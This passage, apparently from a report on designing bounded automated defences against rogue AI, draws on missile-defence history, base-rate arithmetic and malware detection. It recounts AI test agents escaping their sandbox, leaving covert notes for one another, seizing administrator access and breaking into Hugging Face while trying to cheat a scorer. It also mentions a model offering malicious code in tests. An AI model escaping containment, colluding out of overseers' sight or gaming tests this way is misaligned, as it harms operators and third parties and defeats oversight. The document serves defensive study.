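The British account is more useful for designing a bounded defence. Transponders break, and a system's criteria are too loose if one broken transponder can get an aircraft shot down. The Ministry of Defence also says that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

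On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also identified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch.

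Agreement between detectors is good evidence only when they make their mistakes independently. Two independent systems that are each wrong in one case in a thousand will both be wrong in about one case in a million. Two Patriot batteries tracking the same jet with the same kind of equipment, and sharing their conclusions, may not be much better than one.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory review of how people and machine worked together, found that the problem was already known. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct this in later software, and operators' training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The finite test programme had found the fault,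 but the Army did not fully act on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the U.S. Defense Department, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and hit at least eight of them. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in airspace monitored by about 60 Patriot units. Hawley counts eleven engagements by U.S. units, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

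Patriot made two mistakes in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about one in 20,000. The rate per radar observation must have been lower still, since the board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Yet nearly a fifth of Patriot's U.S. engagements were against friendly aircraft, because there were so many of them.

The board's remedy was to give operators more control. That helps if the operators know something that the software does not, but the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did not in December 2024, when they shot down a U.S. Navy Super Hornet that was about to land on a carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those that Houthi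 forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet. The ship's IFF system had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The Navy's investigators blamed the commanding officer's decision to shoot. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that they found the shootdown entirely avoidable.

### When real attacks are rare

On a computer network, the equivalent of a track is a series of events, such as logins, file copies and connections between machines. A password or cryptographic key serves as the IFF reply. An intruder who has stolen the password gives the correct reply, and no physical law makes a hostile login look different from a friendly one. A rogue AI may not need to steal a password if it already works through accounts that its operators gave it. When GPT-6 Astra offered malicious code to a simulated open-source project in AISI's tests, the visible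 event was a stranger submitting code, which routinely happens for good reasons.

The number of harmless events matters even more. The base rate is the share of observed objects or events that really are attacks. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks that a detector catches and f for the share of harmless events that set it off. Then

share of alarms that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

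A good detector might catch 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. Suppose it is used both in the air, where one fast inbound track in ten is hostile, and on a network, where one event in a million is an attack.

| | Inbound tracks | Network events |
|---|---|---|
| Number observed | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Attacks among them | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that raise an alarm | 99 | 990 |
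| Harmless events that raise an alarm | About 1 | About 1 million |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 99% | About 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the air, a crew could reasonably let it fire by itself. On the network, about 999 alarms in 1,000 are false. A company with ten million events a day would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms, which at five minutes each would take more than a hundred people a full working day.

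Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 0.1% of its alarms on the network would still be real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a thousandfold, to about one in a million. To make 99% of them real, as in the air, they would have to cut it to about one in 100 million.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare the detected event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what intrusion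 detection can do.

The calculation treats each event separately, but real attacks leave more than one trace, so a defender could act only when three detectors raised an alarm. If the detectors were independent, a harmless event would set off all three once in a billion times, and nearly every triple alarm would be real. But detectors can make the same mistake, as they did at Karbala. A backup program that copies thousands of files at night is likely to look suspicious to all three at once.

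A defender can also change the base rate by choosing where to look. Many organisations set up a false account or server that no employee has any reason to touch, so almost any activity there deserves attention. If one event in ten on such a server is hostile, the left-hand column of the table applies again. A decoy like this is a good place for a narrow automatic defence, although it catches only intruders who happen to touch it.

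Network defenders have an advantage over a Patriot crew because they can respond to a doubtful login by requiring another proof of identity, whereas the crew cannot recall a missile after it hits. A large company could tolerate ten thousand extra prompts a day, though they would annoy staff, but locking ten thousand accounts a day would do more damage than most intruders. A defence can tolerate more false alarms when its response is less disruptive, but such a response is also easier for a capable attacker to get past.

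### Why no program can recognise every virus

Fred Cohen showed in *Computer Viruses* (1984) that nobody can build a computer virus detector that makes no mistakes, so perfect detection is not a way to escape the arithmetic for viruses. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

His proof works by contradiction. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. Given any program, it always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Now write a program P that contains a copy of the checker and does the following:

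1. P runs the checker on P itself.
2. If the answer is "virus", P stops and does nothing.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.

P spreads if the checker answers "not a virus" and never spreads if it answers "virus". Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Cohen showed that every checker gets some program wrong or never finishes on it. P defeats the particular checker it contains, and a different checker might classify it correctly. A checker may still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter, and it may answer "unsure" about the rest. It can even catch every virus if users accept false alarms. A rule that flags any program able to modify other programs would catch P, but it would also flag every installer and software update.

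Defenders can also avoid having to identify threats. A computer that runs only programs from an approved list does not need to classify the others, and a virus cannot infect program files that cannot be changed. Like a no-fire sector, these measures restrict what can happen regardless of who is behind it. They also restrict useful work, and they depend on the approved list being sound, which an attack on the software supply chain undermines.

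Missile defence has never faced Cohen's problem in this form, because an interceptor's designers need a rule that covers only the objects that could plausibly be flying toward the ship. But people can write a program to do almost anything, so a defender who wants a finite list of programs has to create it, usually by forbidding all others.

### Learning what normal looks like

An anomaly detector learns from a record of ordinary traffic, rather than a list of threats, and flags whatever departs from that record. In principle, it could catch an attack nobody had seen before, which makes it attractive against an inventive AI. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations hardly ever used such detectors despite years of research and good laboratory results.

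Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning works best when a system has seen examples of every category and has to decide which one a new case resembles, as in reading handwritten digits. Patriot's problem is roughly of this kind. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This assumes that the examples cover all normal traffic, which Sommer and Paxson call a closed world assumption, and it doesn't hold on real networks.

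Ordinary traffic is also far more varied than outsiders expect. Volumes change sharply from hour to hour, new applications appear, and misconfigured machines send nonsense for weeks. A detector loose enough to accept all this will miss many attacks, and a stricter one will raise alarms all day. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is unusual. The operator must then find out whether the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as the accounts department closing the year's books. Sommer and Paxson call this distance between "unusual" and "hostile" a semantic gap.

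They also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in security than in online shopping. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do far more damage. Researchers had trouble even measuring the error rates, because companies rarely share real network traffic and much of the published work used artificial data from the late 1990s. An attacker who studies the detector can also cause more errors.

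Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still help here. They advised researchers to say exactly which attacks a detector is meant to find, keep its scope narrow and work out why it raises each alarm. This advice is close to recommending bounded defences, though following it means giving up on catching everything.

Language models have since narrowed the semantic gap, because they can examine a suspicious item and write out the evidence for a verdict. Microsoft's Project Ire, an AI system that takes software apart to judge whether it is malicious, works this way. It examines files, not network traffic, so it tests the problem Cohen studied more than the one Sommer and Paxson studied. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) reports two trials. On a public set of Windows drivers, the system caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless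 ones. On nearly 4,000 difficult files that Microsoft's other automatic tools could not classify, it caught 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones.

Microsoft also reported that 89% of the difficult files the system flagged were malicious. With a 26% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, the formula gives that figure only if more than half of the files were malicious to begin with. If one file in a thousand were malicious, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At that rate, the share of real alarms for the drivers would drop from 98% to about 4%.

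These are Microsoft's figures for its own system from August 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. But if one file in a thousand were malicious and the detection rate on the difficult files stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.03% for half the alarms to be real. Microsoft avoided this problem by giving Project Ire files that earlier tools had already set aside as doubtful. Those tools raised the base rate of malicious files, much as a fleet's outer defences raise the base rate of real threats for Phalanx.

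## How long an attack lasts and how long the defender must act

A ship under missile attack has very little time to sort threats from harmless objects, because a missile skimming the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. The horizon is about √(2Rh) away from a height h, where R is the Earth's radius. Radar engineers increase R by a third in this formula because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward. For a radar 15 metres above the water, the horizon is about 16 kilometres away, and a missile flying at 5 metres comes into view about 9 kilometres beyond that, so the radar can first detect it at about 25 kilometres.

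A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers about 25 kilometres in 84 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 28 seconds. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres has the slower missile in range for five seconds and the faster one for less than two.

### A ship's time budget

The ship also carries interceptor missiles that reach further than the gun, but launching and guiding them must fit into the same 84 or 28 seconds as the rest of the defence. Suppose the ship needs six seconds to confirm the track and launch an interceptor, then three seconds after each attempt to see whether it worked before launching again. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and cannot hit anything closer than two kilometres.

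| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 84 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time within the gun's reach | 5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Interceptor shots if the system fires by itself | 6 | 2 |
| Interceptor shots if an officer first takes ten seconds to approve | 5 | 1 |

The officer's ten seconds make almost no difference against the slower missile but halve the number of shots the defender can take at the faster one. If each shot had an independent 70% chance of hitting, the share of fast missiles that got past the interceptors would rise from 9% to 30%.

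A navy can gain time by raising the radar. An aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile about 400 kilometres away, which gives more than seven minutes even at 900 metres per second. The time available therefore depends partly on the fleet's equipment, and a ship that has lost its radar aircraft has to rely much more on automatic fire.

An intercontinental missile's 40-minute flight gives the defender more time, but not all of it is useful. The American Physical Society's study group divides the flight into three phases.

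| Phase | Length | Where the interceptors must be | Time for people to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost (engines burning) | 3 to 5 minutes | Near the launch site or in orbit above it | Seconds at most |
| Midcourse (coasting in space) | 20 to 30 minutes | Possibly thousands of kilometres away | Several minutes |
| Terminal (falling through the air) | Under a minute | Very close to the area they protect | None, unless people decide earlier in the flight |

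The terminal phase is the shortest, but people can approve a terminal defence while the warhead is still in space, when they already know that a real missile is on its way. They have no such warning in boost-phase defence, so any time they spend deciding comes out of the interceptor's 100 to 200 seconds of flight. An interceptor averaging 4 kilometres per second can reach 600 kilometres in 150 seconds, but only 480 if people spend 30 of those seconds deciding. Since the area within reach shrinks with the square of the distance, a defence based in orbit would need roughly 56% more interceptors to cover the same ground.

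The estimate of 1,600 orbiting interceptors allows no time for verification. Adding thirty seconds for human judgement would raise it to about 2,500. The Congressional Budget Office, in an estimate that Lamb and Grego cite, priced a system of 1,000 to 2,000 interceptors at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, so the extra 900 would probably cost more than $100 billion. Few governments would pay that much for thirty seconds of human judgement when letting the system fire by itself is cheaper.

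### Approval in advance and authority that ends

When the window is short, people have to approve shots before the attack. A captain who switches on an automatic gun is approving shots at objects that nobody has seen yet, based on a description of them. That description has to be right beforehand, which is one reason engineers put so much work into the engagement envelope.

The same short window makes this advance approval easier to accept. An engagement that lasts seconds does not require the gun to plan for next week, acquire resources or protect itself from being switched off. When the missile is destroyed or the magazine is empty, the gun can return to standby, a safe state in which it does nothing. The crew can then review the recordings and change a setting before the next attack.

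Review between engagements helps only if somebody acts on it quickly. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart, and any changes made after the first incident did not prevent the second.

A weapon may also be authorised to fire for much longer than it spends firing. A ship that keeps Phalanx in automatic mode throughout a combat zone may have a gun able to fire at any moment for weeks, even if it fires for only twenty seconds or not at all.

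U.S. policy allows for cases where the defender has little time to act. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vessel or vehicle against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, the defence is local, and they select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.

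These conditions closely match the limits of a bounded defence. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still undergo realistic testing against opponents who take countermeasures. All autonomous weapons must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask its operator before continuing, so an engagement that overruns ends in a safe state by default.

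The Department of Defense excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" from the directive, so a system built to fight a rogue AI inside a computer network would not need the senior review or the exemption from it.

The policy may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, says the U.S. military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to state that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive uses the argument from speed to justify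 a narrow exemption for local defence, but the same argument could come to justify a much wider one.

### Saturation

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more missiles at once than the defence can stop in the time available. Suppose a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres needs two seconds of fire to destroy each missile and one second to swing to the next. If several missiles arrive together at 300 metres per second, they cross that range in five seconds, so the gun can destroy two and the rest get through.

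At that rate, the gun has enough ammunition for ten missiles, but it runs out of time long before using it all. If the missiles came three seconds apart, the gun might stop all ten. The attacker chooses the spacing, so it can defeat a gun that works perfectly and stays within its limits.

A defence with less time also needs more interceptors. Suppose again that each of the 44 interceptors in Ground-based Midcourse Defense had an independent 55% chance of hitting. If the defence could fire up to four at a warhead, one at a time, and fire again only after seeing a miss, it would use about 1.7 interceptors per warhead on average, and the 44 would be enough for about 25 warheads. If it had no time to check and fired four at once, they would be enough for eleven. The study group considered a salvo of ten North Korean missiles, which would take 50 interceptors at five per missile, more than the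 system has.

Advance warning helps the defender considerably. When Iran fired medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, Israel, the United States and their allies had time to prepare, and they intercepted 70–80% of the missiles, according to Lamb and Grego.

Saturation weakens human supervision too. If ten missiles cross the horizon together at 900 metres per second, an officer approving each shot separately would have under three seconds per shot. In practice, the officer can only let the whole system run or switch it off. This supervision still bounds the defence, because someone can end it, but it does little to correct individual mistakes.

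One ship can run out of shots while its neighbours still have plenty, so it makes sense to link their defences. But linking them loosens the limit on where automatic weapons can operate. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive exempted weapons for the static defence of crewed installations and the "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. The 2023 version also exempts networked defence, including weapons that are not at the installation they protect, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Department had good military reasons for these additions, but each lets an automatic weapon fire from further away or in more situations.

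### Intrusions that last for days

A missile attack begins when the missile is launched and ends when it hits or misses. Attacks on computer networks have much less definite boundaries. Security companies measure their length with two figures:

- Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry into a network and its discovery. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the median at 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024.
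- Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine it controls to another one. CrowdStrike, another security company, put the average for criminal groups in 2024 at 48 minutes, and the fastest case at 51 seconds.

Dwell-time figures include only intrusions that somebody discovered. An intruder still hidden after three years does not count toward the median, so the typical intrusion may last longer than that. But criminals who lock up a company's files for ransom reveal themselves, which lowers the median. Both figures mostly describe human attackers.

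The best-documented long attack by AI systems took place in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had tried to cut the agents taking the test off from the internet and from one another, but some got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

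OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence below. "Repository" here means an internal store from which the agents could install software.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the repository and, by 26 May, reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the repository | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and let the run continue |
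| 4–7 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | After a second alert, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its link to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July; it went public the next day |

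Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent six days on site, relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse the records, and had no part in checking OpenAI's account.

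Within Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools. That puts detection roughly two to five days after the break-in. The company judged that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not yet know whose agents they were.

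OpenAI did not either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. This was nine days after the break-in and 55 days after the agents first escaped to the internet in May.

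Wijk and colleagues report that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though they could not establish why so many ended together. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. Either purpose would have lapsed with the test. An attacker with a longer-lasting aim would have had reason to stay hidden.

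### Whether slowness makes a defence harder to bound

A defender must keep watching for as long as an attack lasts, so a slow attack makes the watching harder to bound. But it makes the response easier to bound. Once the defender has found a slow attack, people usually have time to approve each action and set its limits, so nobody needs to give a machine authority in advance. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. A ship's crew facing a missile would not have time to work through a list like that.

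The advantage exists only after the defender detects the attack. A crew can leave Phalanx off until the ship enters dangerous waters, but a company cannot tell which weeks will be dangerous, so its defender has to watch all the time. The defender also has to keep a record of past activity. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when an account copies 20 or more files in an hour, and the counter resets each hour. An intruder who takes 19 files an hour can copy 10,000 files in about 22 days without an alarm. If the rule also limits each day's total to 200, the theft takes 50 days. Counting over a longer period slows the intruder, but the defender then has to keep a longer record of everyone's activity on the network, and harmless work also adds up to suspicious totals.

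Defenders against rogue AI may need to track evidence over a particularly long period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control over AI systems will most likely emerge gradually. The institute proposes a method from intelligence work, in which analysts track a fixed list of warning signs, such as deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and assign a level from 0 to 5. Signs seen only in research are at Level 1. Level 4 includes cases with measurable harm or evidence of strategic concealment. The OpenAI agents' behaviour would have been at Level 1 in early May, and by mid-July it had some of the features of Level 4. An observer who looked at each week separately would have seen a series of oddities and might have missed the trend.

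Such an observer need not be dangerous. A system that only watches and raises alarms can do very little, however long it runs, just as a radar can turn for months without hurting anyone. The risk comes from letting the same system both read everything and act on what it finds. Separating the two keeps action bounded, provided the people who receive the alarms understand them.

OpenAI's response suffered more from misunderstanding the warning signs than from a lack of time. The June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff correctly traced it to the agents but judged that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that leaders responsible for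 incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Staff could hardly have read the second board at its busiest, when it received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or about one every six seconds.

A slow attack can also contain very fast stages. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over 13 hours, starting on Saturday 11 July, and all three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded in 2024 took 51 seconds, less time than a subsonic missile takes to arrive from the horizon. A defender again needs advance approval to act in stages like these.

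The approval can be narrow, though. A company might allow a program to disconnect any one machine for an hour when that machine behaves in a way the company has listed, and then require a person to renew the disconnection or end it. The program needs no plan, its authority expires, and a mistake interrupts work on one machine for an hour. A gun crew does something similar, but the program can undo its response, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

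OpenAI has some evidence that a defender with a short task could have helped. In a setting called auto-review, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out, and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The reviewer checks one step at a time, which avoids much of the need to watch for weeks. But OpenAI tested it on an incident it already understood, and the method only works for a defender who can intercept the agent's actions. OpenAI could do this but had not switched the reviewer on, and Hugging Face could not because the agents belonged to someone else.

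Ending a slow attack is also harder than ending a short one. A missile crew knows within seconds whether an engagement is over. In the OpenAI attack, agents running a different OpenAI model found material on 19 July that the earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator control of the repository. Nobody had directed them to it. OpenAI reported that all work with the original family of models was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack to its own agents, it found and shut down one more version that it had missed.

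## Attackers that change their method in response

An adaptive attacker observes the defence and changes its method in response. A missile in flight can do this only to a small extent. It can swerve as hard as its airframe allows, and some missiles release decoys, but it cannot redesign itself or send the next one information about what went wrong. Its makers can study which missiles got through, change the design or the tactics, and fire again months or years later.

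An AI system attacking a computer network may not need such a pause. It can fail, work out why and try something else within a single attack.

### Patriot in Ukraine

Ukraine relies on Patriot to stop Russian ballistic missiles, mainly the Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified both to follow an ordinary path at first and then dive steeply or manoeuvre. The newspaper found that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, even though Russia fired fewer of them (The Moscow Times, 2025). It used Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Center for Information Resilience, a London research group.

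The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency had noticed the problem earlier. It attributed Ukraine's difficulty intercepting Russian ballistic missiles to improvements that let the missiles "change trajectory and perform maneuvers", according to a report to Congress on the second quarter of 2025 by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025). The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes the report.

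In *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Tyshchenko, 2025), air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says that Patriot engages ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and that if a missile oscillates as it nears the target, the system has more trouble calculating where to intercept it. He also says that missiles can arrive from several directions, and one radar cannot watch them all.

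The fall from 37% to 6% may exaggerate the change. RUSI's *Iskander*, by two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, uses a dataset compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. Russia fired 179 ballistic missiles between June and the end of September 2025, and Ukraine intercepted 67, or 37%. Six engagements accounted for 52 of those interceptions, and in 36 of the 50 attacks Ukraine intercepted none. One good night can therefore move a month's average. Ukraine also had only six Patriot batteries, so some of the missiles that got through were probably never in range of one.

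Other counts for the same weeks also differ. A monthly air-war monitor from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, gives 44% for August. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* (2026) gives about 33% for a 30-day period in August and September.

RUSI's analysts weigh three explanations for the decline:

- Russia may be firing the missiles on a higher, steeper path. They would then arrive faster, and because the sideways force available from the air grows with the square of the speed, a missile flying twice as fast could turn four times as hard. Its range would be shorter.
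- The Iskander's decoys may have improved, which would fit the reports of a software upgrade.
- Russia may be firing larger salvos. The analysts find this unconvincing, since on some readings of the data Ukraine did better against large salvos than small ones.

They reach no firm conclusion. PAC-3, Patriot's most agile interceptor, has been tested against targets much faster than an Iskander, which is one reason to doubt that steeper paths are the explanation.

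Interception rates recovered in early 2026 and then fell again. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) recorded nearly 40% in January, which it thought a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors might explain. It linked April's fall to a shortage of interceptors after heavy use in the conflict with Iran. The latest figure comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which relies on an independent group's estimate of how many missiles Russia launched.

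| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the summer | 20 of 128 (16%) | RUSI |
| August 2025 | 37% | The Moscow Times |
| September 2025 | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 (18%) | RUSI |
| January 2026 | Nearly 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 41% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
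| September to late November 2026 | 26 of about 331 (8%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The last row is probably weak evidence about missile design. The estimate of 331 launches in 83 days is about 120 a month, and President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Even if every interceptor had hit, Ukraine would have stopped only about one missile in ten. The shortage also makes the earlier figures hard to interpret, because the interception rate falls both when interceptors miss and when batteries have none to fire.

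Still, each side seems to have been responding to the other. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that Ukraine went on intercepting a remarkable number of the modified missiles, and that Russia then made the final dive considerably steeper. Russia also changed what it fired. According to Welsch, its use of jet-powered long-range drones was sporadic up to July 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shahed-238 drones among October's interceptions. Jet-powered drones therefore went from rare to common targets in about three months, and this required no new invention because they were already in production.

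### Parnas's case against the Strategic Defense Initiative

Forty years before Patriot's troubles in Ukraine, a computer scientist had argued that no software could be trusted to stop a determined nuclear power. President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against thousands of Soviet warheads, in 1983. David Parnas joined a panel advising on its computing, resigned in 1985 and published his reasons that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Several of them concern the enemy's freedom to choose:

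- Nobody can specify the threat beforehand. The software must recognise warheads and decoys that the enemy designs and may change, and it must run on a network that the enemy will be attacking in unpredictable ways.
- Nobody can test the system realistically, since that would take something like a full-scale Soviet attack. A simulated attack contains only what its authors thought of.
- Nobody can repair the software in battle. Large programs usually become dependable after people have used them, found faults and fixed them, but a nuclear attack would be over in about half an hour.

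These objections support one another. Engineers often start with a wrong specification and correct it after testing or early use exposes the mistake. Parnas argued that SDI would have neither opportunity.

Another group of advisers to the programme, the Eastport Study Group, replied in 1985 that a loosely connected system would be manageable. Each battle station would work largely on its own, so engineers could test one station and infer how the whole system would behave. This design deals well with some faults, but it does not help much against a new decoy, because the decoy would fool every station that used the same recognition software.

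Some twenty years later The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, published a different reply, by a programmer with nearly fifty years' experience. He argues that software is the most dependable tool ever made, because it gives the same output for the same input every time and engineers can test it without breaking it. He says ordinary programs are full of faults because customers won't pay for better ones, and guesses that a thoroughly debugged version of a $200 word processor would cost nearer $2,000. In his view, a government protecting itself from nuclear missiles would pay the difference, and the calculations would be familiar, since a ballistic missile's course "can be predicted with great accuracy from just a few observations".

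He may well be right about bugs, but Parnas's first objection is about the specification, and a program can carry out the wrong specification perfectly. The essay responds that countries such as North Korea would struggle to build convincing decoys, but the American Physical Society's study group doubts this. The essay also describes missiles as following a predictable course, which is true of a warhead coasting through space but not of an Iskander missile.

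Parnas's objections are much weaker when applied to the defence of a single ship. Navies know the main types of anti-ship missile and can observe them in use. They can test a gun fairly realistically by flying target drones at it, as often as the budget allows. If a fault shows up in one engagement, they can repair it before the next, and the repair helps every other ship with the same gun. A gun that stops half the missiles that reach it is still worth having, whereas a shield that stopped 95% of 5,000 nuclear warheads would let 250 through.

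Defence against rogue AI resembles SDI in that nobody can list the attacks beforehand. It resembles the ship in that defenders get practice and sometimes have time for repairs. Small attacks on computer networks happen every day, and some attacks last long enough for defenders to fix what failed. Whether the repairs arrive in time depends on how quickly the attacker changes its method.

### Attackers that retry within hours

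An attacker can probe a defence, observe what happens, change its method and try again. Suppose an intruder is copying files from a server and the account it is using gets locked. It may guess that it copied too many files too quickly, so it switches to a second account and works more slowly. If that account is locked too, it may suspect that the time of day or the choice of server triggered the lock.

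A missile designer can also test a defence and adapt to the result, but each test uses up a missile, and the designer learns little more than whether it arrived. Russia also can't buy a Patriot battery to practise on. A software attacker can often try again within seconds, and many security products are sold to anyone, so it can make its mistakes privately on its own copy.

Suppose each variant an attacker tries has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. After 69 tries the attacker has an even chance of success, and after 300 tries about a 95% chance. At one try a minute, 300 tries take five hours. But if every failure loses the attacker a stolen account, and a new one takes a day to obtain, 300 tries against the same filter take about ten months. A defender can slow the attacker by making each failure harder to recover from, or by hiding the result, such as by raising a silent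 alarm instead of locking the account.

The calculation treats the attacker as a random guesser, but an attacker that learns from its failures will need fewer tries. Until recently the slow step was usually "modify", because a person had to think of something new. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a new route to the internet within about three days of OpenAI blocking the old ones, which suggests how short this step can now be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published language model safeguards it tested.

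### How fast malware detectors go out of date

Tests of malware detectors give a rough measure of how long a fixed defence lasts when attackers keep changing their methods. Researchers train a detector on programs from one period, then test it only on programs that appeared later. They usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. A score of 1 is perfect.

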